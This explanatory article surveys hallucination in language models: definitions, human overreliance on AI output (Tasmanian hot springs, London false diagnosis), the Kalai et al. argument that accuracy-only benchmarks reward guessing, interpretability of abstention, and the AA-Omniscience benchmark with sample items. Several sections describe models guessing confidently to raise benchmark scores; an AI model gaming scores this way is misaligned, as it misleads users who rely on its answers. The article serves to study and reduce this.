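# Hallucination in Language Models and How Carefully People Check AI Output

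## What hallucination and automation complacency mean

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program trained on a vast body of writing to predict the next piece of text, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on LLMs. Some of the fluent text they produce is false. Researchers call an output a hallucination when it is plausible and confidently stated but false, or when the source it should be based on does not support it.

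How much harm a hallucination does depends partly on whether the reader checks the output against another source, which may reveal the error before they act on it. Researchers call it automation complacency when a person monitors an automated system less closely than its reliability and the stakes warrant.

In July 2025 the website of a small company, Tasmania Tours, published an AI-generated list of the best hot springs in Tasmania. The list included Weldborough, a former tin-mining village that has never had hot springs. *How an AI-generated travel website sent tourists to a non-existent hot spring* (Saueurs, 2026) describes a steady stream of visitors, including a group of 24 drivers who had made a detour. The company's owner had hired an outside marketing firm that used AI. He said that he normally had posts reviewed before publication, but that some went out by mistake while he was abroad.

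Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reports a clinical case from London in which a healthy man in his twenties was invited to a diabetic eye screening although he did not have diabetes. He had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis. An AI tool that summarizes incoming documents for doctors' practices had produced a record that omitted the tonsillitis and listed chest pain, probable heart disease and type 2 diabetes, with drugs and doses. The record gave the sender as "Health Hospital" at 456 Care Road, Health City. According to a health service representative, a member of staff noticed the mistake but was distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one.

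### From translation software to chatbots

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) trace the word "hallucination" in machine learning to filling in details that the input does not contain. Some researchers did this on purpose, so the word did not always refer to a fault. For instance, software that sharpens a blurred photograph of a face has to make up plausible detail.

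In language research, "hallucination" soon came to mean a fault. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, used it for translations "completely untethered from the source material". Such output did not have to be convincing. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) counts a translation that repeats the same phrase over and over as a hallucination, though any reader would notice the error.

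Research on automatic summaries gave "hallucination" a stricter meaning. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) took 500 BBC articles and asked annotators to mark every part of a one-sentence summary that the article did not support. They found at least one in more than 70% of the summaries. The systems are long obsolete, but the definition is still used. Under it, even a true statement can be a hallucination. One article concerned Zac Goldsmith's selection as Conservative candidate for mayor of London. A system's summary called him "Zac Goldwin", said he was seeking the Labour candidacy, and dated the election to 2016. The year was right, but it also counted as a hallucination because the article did not contain it. The journalist's own summary had added the year too. However, more than 90% of the material that systems added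 from outside the article was wrong.

Chatbots often answer questions without being given a source document. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes how the meaning of hallucination broadened to cover this case. Researchers had defined it as content "unfaithful to the provided source", and many began to treat general world knowledge as the source. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) drops the source from its definition and describes hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models".

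### Factuality, faithfulness and neighbouring errors

Both meanings of "hallucination" are still in use, so it helps to have a name for each. A factuality error is a false statement about the world, while a faithfulness error is a statement that contradicts or adds to the document the model had to work from. The claim about the Weldborough springs is a factuality error. The London summary contained both kinds of error, since it was unfaithful to the hospital's document and false about the patient. The two often occur together.

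An answer can be true and still contradict the text the model was given. Liu and colleagues imagine a user who gives a model the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries would probably call that a hallucination because it contradicts the text, while one who works on general knowledge questions would call it correct. Liu and colleagues would require anyone who reports a hallucination rate to state what counts as the truth for the task, how much of it the model could see, and which source takes priority when sources conflict. That seems right, and differences in these choices explain why a model can improve on one test of hallucination while getting worse on another.

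An audit in Ontario shows how official use of the labels varies. The province had tested AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the medical note, on simulated conversations between doctors and patients. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) reports that nine of 20 products added steps nobody had mentioned, such as blood tests or a referral for therapy, and 12 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) lists "incorrect information, AI hallucinations and incomplete information" as separate items. Under the definitions given here, the wrong drug and the invented blood test are both faithfulness errors.

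Some researchers do not count outdated answers as hallucinations. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the term only for output that conflicts with the training data or with text the user supplied. It gives the example of a model whose training data end in September 2023. When a user asks in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, the model answers Tokyo instead of Paris. Under the paper's definition this is not a hallucination, because the answer agrees with the training data. The distinction helps developers, who can fix an outdated answer by supplying newer information, but it helps readers less because they cannot tell an outdated answer from an invented one by looking at it.

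Lying also differs from hallucination because it requires an intent to deceive. Farquhar and colleagues exclude cases in which a model produces a falsehood in pursuit of a reward. Liu and colleagues go further and exclude what they call incentive errors, in which training has favoured confident answers even when the model has signs of its own uncertainty. This exclusion seems hard to apply from outside the model. Under their formal test, any output that contains a false claim is a hallucination, including a confident guess that turns out to be wrong. OpenAI also treats this reward for guessing as a central reason that hallucinations persist.

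Models also make mistakes of reasoning. A model may report a patient's weight and the dose per kilogram correctly but multiply them wrongly. Farquhar and colleagues treat systematic failures of reasoning as a separate problem, but medical researchers often do not. Heydari and Alavi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, count reasoning errors as hallucinations. One of the studies they reviewed, *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models* (2025), attributed more than 64% of the hallucinations it examined to faulty reasoning rather than missing knowledge. Heydari and Alavi found no agreed definition in the field, and they warn that this makes it difficult to compare studies or estimate how common hallucinations are.

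In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) call a response confident if it does not openly express uncertainty. They would reserve "hallucination" for confident errors, because a phrase like "I'm not sure, but maybe" warns the reader that the answer may be wrong. Only 35% of the papers they audited defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 agreed that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work.

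Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Calibration is how closely a model's or person's confidence matches how often they are right. When a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence, about 90 are right. A model that knows very little can still be well calibrated if it expresses low confidence in its answers.

### Why some prefer "confabulation"

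In psychiatry, a hallucination is a vivid perception without any external stimulus, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes. A language model does not perceive anything when it answers a question, so some writers prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for when patients "produce false memories without attempting to deceive" (*Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, 2024). *Confabulation* (2024) argues that this word is more considerate of people with mental health disorders and does not imply malice or suggest that the software has senses or consciousness. The same paper acknowledges that the word is still a metaphor borrowed from psychiatry, and many authors use the two terms interchangeably.

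Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" in a narrower sense, for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers the program uses to pick its words. In their example, a model was asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. Given identical instructions, it sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is not. Common misconceptions that a model has learned from its training data don't count as confabulations, because the model repeats them consistently.

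The narrower sense is useful because asking a question repeatedly can expose arbitrary errors. Farquhar and colleagues ask a model the same question about ten times, group the answers by meaning, and measure how widely they scatter across the groups. For example, "Paris" and "It's Paris" go into one group, but three different functions for the same protein go into three. Wide scatter suggests a confabulation. The method outperformed the alternatives they tried, but it cannot detect an error that the model makes every time.

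Kim and colleagues now use "confabulation" for nearly the opposite, a confident error that survives every rephrasing of the question. They take such an error as a sign that the model lacks the knowledge or cannot reach it. If some rephrasing brings out the correct answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". The sotorasib answers would be a semantic illusion in this scheme and a confabulation in the earlier one, even though Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. Readers already know that "hallucination" is vague, but with "confabulation" they have to look up which sense a technical paper uses.

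### Complacency and automation bias

Research on hallucination has mostly examined what the errors are and how often they occur. How users interpret them remains largely unmeasured, according to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*. The terms for the user's side of the problem are older than chatbots and come from research on pilots and other people who supervise automatic equipment.

Automation complacency, as defined above, means monitoring a system less carefully than one should. A shopkeeper who never checks a calculator's sums is not complacent, because calculators hardly ever get sums wrong, but a doctor who signs AI-drafted notes without reading them may well be. To tell whether someone who rarely checks is complacent, we therefore need to know how often the system makes errors and how much harm an error could do.

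Automation bias means giving an automated output more weight than the other available evidence justifies. It can happen even when the person is paying full attention. For example, a doctor might study an X-ray carefully, see what looks like a fracture, and still send the patient home because the software reported "no fracture".

Researchers sort the resulting mistakes into two kinds. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, as the practice in London did when it entered a false diagnosis that led to a screening invitation. An omission error is missing something because the automated aid did not point it out. For example, a doctor hears a patient mention a penicillin allergy, then signs a drafted note without noticing that it leaves the allergy out. Both terms describe what the person does, so "omission" refers to the doctor's oversight rather than the gap in the note. Omission errors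 are probably harder to prevent by proofreading, since the note contains no false sentence to notice.

### Skepticism, verification and reliance

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of how people handle AI advice while working on a task, distinguishes three things that the phrase "trusted the AI too much" combines: skepticism, verification and reliance. Skepticism is recognizing that an output may be wrong or may need checking. Verification is checking it against another source, though a person can check and still miss the error. Reliance is letting the output affect a decision. Overreliance means following wrong outputs, and underreliance means rejecting right ones.

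Skepticism, verification, and reliance can each occur without the others. A patient who doubts a hospital chatbot's instruction to fast before a blood test, but looks nothing up and eats breakfast as usual, shows only skepticism. If the chatbot was right, she has also underrelied on it. A pharmacist who compares every AI-drafted prescription with the patient's chart because the rules require it is verifying, but may have no doubts about the draft and has not yet made a decision. A tourist who reads about Weldborough and turns off the highway without doubting or checking the article shows only reliance.

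In the London case, the member of staff doubted the summary and found the errors, but the practice still ended up relying on the false record. Neither a survey question about trust nor a count of the records staff had opened would have revealed this failure.

Doubt can also fail to change behaviour in a more ordinary way. *Behavioral indicators of overreliance during interaction with conversational language models* (2026), one of the studies in the review, followed 77 people who worked with a chatbot that researchers had seeded with plausible falsehoods. The people who overrelied most had a habit of hesitating over a false statement and then accepting it.

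Researchers have mostly measured reliance, the last step, because it is easy to measure. Of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate, all examine reliance, six examine verification and two examine skepticism. To measure reliance, an experimenter can write a vignette (a short patient case with a known right answer), attach wrong advice, and count how many participants follow it. But the count does not show whether those participants never doubted the advice, doubted it but did not check, or checked but missed the error. Each of these problems would need a different remedy.

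It also does not show whether a human adviser would have fared differently. Blanchard and colleagues note that in ordinary cooperative conversation, too, people rarely stop to assess whether a statement is true unless something prompts them. They think the field does not yet have the evidence to settle whether AI advisers used by organizations make people less watchful than conventional search or other sources do.

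### Errors left after checking

The number of errors left in AI-generated drafts depends on both the rate of hallucination and the amount of checking. Suppose an office produces 100 drafts with AI, and they contain *E* errors. Staff check a share *c* of the drafts and find a share *d* of the errors in the drafts they check. If errors are equally common in checked and unchecked drafts, the number left is *E* × (1 − *c* × *d*). The figures below are hypothetical.

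| Errors in 100 drafts | Drafts checked | Errors found in checked drafts | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70% | 80% | 2.24 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 20% | 80% | 0.32 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 70% | 80% | 1.12 | 0.88 |

A better model halves the errors, from 4 to 2. If staff respond by checking 20% of drafts instead of 70%, the errors left after checking fall only from 1.76 to 1.68, because each error's chance of going uncaught rises from 44% to 84%. If they kept checking 70%, 0.88 errors would be left. If they checked only 15%, as many errors would be left as before the better model.

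The formula is too pessimistic if staff can tell which drafts look doubtful and check those first, though this can help only so much because hallucinations are plausible almost by definition. It is too optimistic if people who rarely see errors also get worse at spotting them, because *d* would then fall along with *c*.

The office with the better model and fewer checks is not necessarily complacent. It lets through about as many errors as before while doing 50 fewer checks per 100 drafts, which could be sensible for holiday brochures but reckless for drug doses.

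## Why a language model invents a birthday it does not know

In May 2025 researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available language model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

The birthday example comes from a 2025 OpenAI paper on why models hallucinate, which Kalai co-wrote. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published the final version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in April 2026. They trace invented answers to two stages of training. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, creates a tendency to guess. Later training could remove that tendency, but developers choose between models using tests on which guessing raises the score.

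### From writing text to judging it

A pretrained model assigns a probability to every piece of text, including "Adam Kalai was born on 3 July" and the same sentence with any other date. Kalai and colleagues compare producing text with the seemingly easier task of deciding whether a statement is valid. In their yes-or-no test, half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are plausible errors picked at random.

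Any language model can take the test without extra training. We look up the probability that the model assigns to a statement and count this as a "yes" if it is above a cutoff, and as a "no" otherwise. The cutoff is 1 divided by the number of plausible errors. Theorem 1 then links the model's performance on the test to the errors it makes when it writes:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

- err is the share of the model's output that is false.
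- err_iiv is the share of the yes-or-no test that the model gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V| / |E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors. It is tiny for birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.
- δ (delta) measures a mismatch between the model and its training text. Take all the statements with probabilities above the cutoff. δ is the difference between the share of the training text they make up and the share of the model's output they make up.

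A model's error rate is at least about twice its misclassification rate, minus two corrections that are usually small. The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucination with real training text, which does contain errors.

Suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday and gives each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365. Every date is below the cutoff of 1/364, so the model answers "no" to all of them. It is wrong only about the true date, but that date makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the cutoff, so δ is zero. The theorem therefore gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

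The factor of two arises because half of the test is true statements and half is errors. If the model gives one false date a probability above the cutoff, it will write that date more than 1/364 of the time. The date makes up only 1/728 of the test, because the 364 errors share half of it, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate in writing as to the error rate on the test. The model may also put some true statements below the cutoff. If these make up 30% of the training text, they make up 15% of the test, and the model misjudges all of them. If δ is close to zero, about 30% of the model's own output must also come from below the cutoff. True statements can fill very little of that 30%, since each has such a low probability, and errors fill the rest.

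A model that always replies "I don't know" never states a falsehood, and the theorem accounts for this through δ. The model's only output is a sentence that makes up a small part of its training text, so δ is close to 1 and the lower limit on errors disappears.

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining rules this out. Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to text that occurs. They show that δ equals how steeply this loss changes when one scales all the probabilities above the cutoff up or down together. If δ were not zero, a small rescaling would lower the loss, and training would move the model in that direction. A small δ is a weak form of calibration because δ compares only one pair of shares. Even a model that considers every statement equally likely achieves it.

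The theorem therefore applies to any model, but it guarantees errors only in one that still matches its training text in this way. Developers can train a model further until it no longer matches. Santosh Vempala, a co-author, said in a talk on the OpenAI work that this later training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn to spell words it has rarely seen because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out a birthday from a person's name. If it didn't learn the date from its training text, it has to guess. Kalai and colleagues call a fact that appears exactly once in the training text a singleton. They prove that for facts like these, which follow no pattern, a calibrated pretrained model's error rate is at least about the share of singletons. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about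 20% of birthdays wrong.

The errors come from people whose birthdays never appeared in the training data. The model may well have learned the birthdays of the singletons, the people who appeared only once, but the singletons provide an estimate of how common the missing people are. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose 1,000 sentences in a sample each give someone's birthday, and 200 of them concern a person who appears only once. The chance that the next such sentence concerns somebody new is then about 20%. Similarly, a birdwatcher who has seen many of the species on her list only once has probably missed a lot of others.

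The exact lower bound on the error rate is the singleton rate minus δ, 2/364, and an allowance for chance of (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. With a million birthday examples, the allowance is nearly 12 percentage points, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of only at least about 8%. With 100 million examples, the guaranteed minimum rises to 18%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model's error rate can come close to the singleton rate, so no proof could raise the bound by much.

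Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier form of the result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The new version covers questions as well as free text, and it allows the training text to contain any number of "I don't know" answers. These do not remove the problem, because a calibrated model reproduces them only about as often as they appear there.

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They used n-gram models, which predict each word from the few before it, and larger language models given examples in the prompt. They varied how often facts were repeated, and separately gave some training examples extra weight to change calibration without changing the share of singletons. The results supported the theory, but they came from small, controlled settings and are better evidence about the formula than about the error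 rate of any commercial chatbot.

The theory also fits the everyday observation that models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, since capitals appear many times in training text. However, singletons cannot explain invented references to books and articles, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that publications usually appear many times, on authors' web pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists. The singleton rate for references should therefore be low, yet models have often invented them. This does not contradict the theorem, which sets only a minimum for errors.

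For these cases, the paper proposes a different cause of misclassification, a model poorly suited to the task. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Their clearer example is counting letters. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Language models process text in chunks called tokens, which often span several letters, making letters hard to count. However, "poor model" is a broad category and does not by itself explain why a model would invent a reference instead of saying that it has none.

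### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

After pretraining, developers train models to follow instructions and avoid falsehoods. Chatbots now hallucinate much less than early models did, but they still guess. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and all three answered incorrectly. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude named an investment fund.

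Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore scores higher on average than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right. With a 10% chance, for example, guessing earns an average of 0.1 points and abstaining earns none. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks, and only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even there, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4 out of 10, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could score 5 or 6.

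On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and its GPT-5-mini 16.0%, so o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy. But o4-mini was wrong on 76.8% of the questions, while GPT-5-mini was wrong on 20.8% and declined to answer most of the rest.

Many school exams discourage guessing by subtracting points for wrong answers, and the same approach works for language models. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −*L*. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*) × *L* on average. This is better than abstaining when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*), which Kalai and colleagues call the threshold *t*. With a penalty of 3 points, *t* is 3/4, so a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

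| Points lost for a wrong answer (*L*) | Chance of being right above which answering pays (*t*) | Average score for answering with a 60% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

Graders can create the same incentives without negative scores by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and *t* points for abstaining. If abstaining earns 0.75 points, answering gives a higher expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

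The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the question. Making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up the number of people an elevator can carry. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question itself. A model could then guess freely when there is no penalty for a wrong answer and hold back when the penalty is high, as students do when they know how an exam is marked.

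### A test with four models

Kalai and colleagues wanted to see whether open rubrics would change which models look best, so they asked which scoring rules would favour a simple remedy for hallucination. With this remedy, the model answers each question twice, gives the first answer if the two agree, and abstains if they do not. They ran this consistency check on SimpleQA in February 2026 with four leading models of the time.

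With Gemini 3 Pro and no scoring rule in the question, the check cut wrong answers from 28% to 9%. It also cut right answers from 71% to 61%, because the model sometimes abstained when its first answer had been correct. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject this change, even though it removed about two thirds of the errors. Both rates also fell with the other three models. In each cell of the table, the first figure is without the check and the second is with it.

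| Model | Right answers, no rule stated | Wrong answers, no rule stated | Right answers, told always to guess | Score when told that errors cost 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 71% → 73% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 50% → 51% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 49% → 51% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 46% → 47% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

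Once the question stated the rule, the version with the check scored higher for every model, even when errors carried no penalty. The earlier procedure had lost 10 points of plain accuracy. That result reversed because, when the rule was always to guess, the researchers had the model use the second step to pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. This change makes sense only when the model has been told that wrong guesses carry no penalty.

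With a one-point penalty for errors, the check improves all four models' scores even when they answered without seeing any rule. Gemini 3 Pro's score, for example, rises from 0.43 to 0.52. Stating the rule did improve the answers that models gave without the check. GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than never answering.

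The experiment shows which version of a model would rank higher under each score, but it does not show that benchmark scores caused today's models to guess, or that developers would release more careful models if leaderboards changed. Both claims are plausible, since companies advertise these scores, but the evidence for them is indirect.

Open rubrics also depend on models adjusting to the rule they are shown, and small models may not. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave the same kind of rule to 12 versions of small open models and found that the prompt's wording affected abstention far more than the stated threshold did. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention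 by less than one percentage point. Without it, the higher threshold made the models abstain slightly less.

Moon then told the models how likely an answer was to be correct, so that they did not have to estimate this themselves. They still barely responded to the threshold. Training one model to follow stated thresholds also worked poorly. At the 75% threshold, the trained model answered only 1% of questions, but when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, it answered more than 90%.

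The four leading models in the *Nature* paper did abstain more as the threshold rose, so Moon's result may not extend to them. Moon's result still shows that a high abstention rate can come from a particular phrasing. A benchmark with open rubrics needs to vary the penalty and check that the model's behaviour changes with it.

### Do models have to hallucinate?

Some researchers argue that no change in training or scoring could eliminate hallucination. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves that no language model can learn every function a computer could calculate, and concludes that models used as general problem solvers will inevitably hallucinate.

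Proofs of this kind use a technique called diagonalization. They start with a numbered list of all possible language models and another of all possible questions. The "true" answer to question 1 is defined as something other than model 1's answer. The true answer to question 2 is defined as something other than the answers of models 1 and 2, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about infinitely many questions, no matter how large or well trained it is.

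The reasoning is valid, but the premise is unusual. The construction above defines the truth as whatever the models get wrong, whereas Kalai's birthday does not depend on what any model says. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), which uses a version of this reasoning, acknowledges that the proof assumes a truth that can be defined from outside the list of models.

These proofs also use a broader definition of hallucination. Xu and colleagues define it as any mismatch between the model's output and the true answer, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination unless it is the true answer. They show that no model can answer everything correctly. This leaves open whether a model could answer the questions it can and abstain on the rest, as Kalai and colleagues hope.

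Infinitely many errors can still be rare. There are infinitely many powers of ten, but only seven from one to a million. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version of the theorem by Xu and colleagues, though, as its title indicates, hallucinations can still be made rare. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi and Wei (2026) study systems that keep making errors forever but at a limited rate, which can even shrink to zero as a share of the output. How carefully a reader should check an answer depends on the error rate, which the inevitability proofs do not give.

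### What a model can tell about its own knowledge

A scoring rule can help only if the model has some internal signal that separates questions it can answer from questions it cannot. Interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of models, has found such signals. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, identified patterns of activity that indicate whether a model recognizes a name, such as that of an athlete or a film. Strengthening or weakening these patterns changed whether the model refused to answer.

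*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces what leads Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, to answer a question or decline it. The researchers studied the model's features, which are patterns of activity that tend to stand for one concept. They found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks something. Other features, including "known answer" features, respond to familiar names and suppress the "can't answer" group. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered "Basketball". When they asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, it declined to answer. They could also make the model invent a sport for Batkin by switching on the "known answer" features.

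The same mechanism might produce invented references. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he did not write. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it answered that it could not name one with confidence. Karpathy's name had activated some of the "known answer" features, though more weakly than Jordan's. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to switch off the refusal, even though the model lacked the fact.

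This explains invented references better than "poor model" does, but it rests on one example in one model. Lindsey and colleagues had to push the features far beyond their normal levels to get clear effects, and some interventions failed. For instance, switching on the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan. They estimate that their tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

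In a larger study, *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined how ten models from five families handle questions that have no answer or lack the necessary information. Just before a model wrote its first word, they compared its strongest tendency to begin an answer with its strongest tendency to begin a phrase like "I don't know". The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance, yet the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. Parts of the network that favour answering tended to act early, while parts that favour abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small add-on program to read these parts directly, and it chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own preference did.

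One explanation is that hallucination is a failure of control rather than of knowledge. If so, better incentives should help a great deal, because the model already has the information it needs and only has to act on it.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, doubt that models have good enough information about which of their answers are wrong. They note that a model can be well calibrated without being able to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. If it is right 60% of the time and attaches 60% confidence to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no help in deciding when to abstain. A more informative measure is the probability that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, where 50% is chance. They report values of about 70% to 85% for realistic factual questions.

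In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, a model starts out wrong on 25% of questions and scores 71% on this measure. To get its errors down to 5%, it has to withhold 52% of its correct answers. A model that scores 85% still has to withhold about 28%, and the loss becomes negligible only at 95% or more. Yona and colleagues argue that developers are often unwilling to give up so many correct answers, and so release models that guess. They would prefer models to give uncertain answers and label them as uncertain.

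In the *Nature* experiment, the consistency check removed about two thirds of Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers and one in seven of its right ones. For Grok 4, it also removed about two thirds of the wrong answers, but more than a quarter of the right ones. These losses of right answers are smaller than the simulation might suggest, though the remaining error rate was well above 5%.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they address different tasks. Nguyen and colleagues mostly tested whether models can detect unanswerable questions, while Yona and colleagues ask whether a model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The second task is probably harder, since a question about the future often looks unanswerable, but a wrong birthday looks just like a right one. Incentives like those Kalai and colleagues propose should lead models to use whatever signals they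 have about whether an answer is right. Incentives can't supply missing signals, however, so a model that is highly confident in a wrong answer will still give it under any confidence threshold.

### What retrieval and web search change

Retrieval means finding documents relevant to a question, either in an organization's own files or on the web, and adding them to the text the model works from. This removes most of the difficulty with a birthday, because the model can read the obituary that gives the date instead of having to memorize the date from that single source. Kalai and colleagues list retrieval among the effective remedies for hallucination.

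Searching also changes what can go wrong. The search may return a page about a different person with the same name, or the model may misread the right page, which would be a faithfulness error. The page itself may also be false. A model that found the Tasmania Tours article could faithfully report the nonexistent hot springs at Weldborough.

Sometimes the search returns a page that lacks the answer. Two of the three question sets that Nguyen and colleagues used imitate this situation, one with passages that do not contain the answer and one with a necessary document removed. Every model they tested still leaned towards answering some of these questions.

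Yona and colleagues add that a model with a search tool still needs some estimate of its own uncertainty. Without one, the model may fail to look up a date it has wrong, or waste time looking up things it has right. It also has no good basis for choosing between a web page and what it learned in training when the two conflict. They report that current search systems tend to search more than necessary.

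Some birthdays are not published anywhere, so even a model with a perfect search engine would have to guess or abstain. A benchmark that gives points only for right answers would still reward guessing.

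## AA-Omniscience: how a benchmark counts invented answers

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, takes points away for wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark, which has 6,000 difficult questions, and reported results for 36 models. Only three gave more right answers than wrong ones. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, got 36% right and about 31% wrong.

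Scores have risen a great deal since then. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of a revised and harder set of questions correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard. Its hallucination rate is about 57%, but this is not the percentage of its answers that are wrong.

### Questions, answers and grades

The questions cover 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the original set from official documentation and other authoritative publications. It then revised or dropped questions that were ambiguous or depended on one particular text. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the system narrowed it to a Privy Council case from 2020. Jackson and colleagues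 tested models from many companies on the questions and used the results to keep the set difficult.

Models answer from memory, without documents or web search. The instructions ask for just the answer and say that admitting ignorance is better than answering incorrectly. A second model compares the answer with the answer key and gives it one of four grades. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that the model can't be certain without checking a source is graded "not attempted".

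A hedged guess can also count as not attempted. In an example from the grader's instructions, a model says it does not know who proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is right, but the model gets neither credit nor a penalty. This fits Kim and colleagues' proposal to reserve "hallucination" for confident errors.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or contained errors. GPT-5.6 Luna replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader. Most models score lower on the new version because the easy questions are gone, so a drop between versions does not mean a model got worse.

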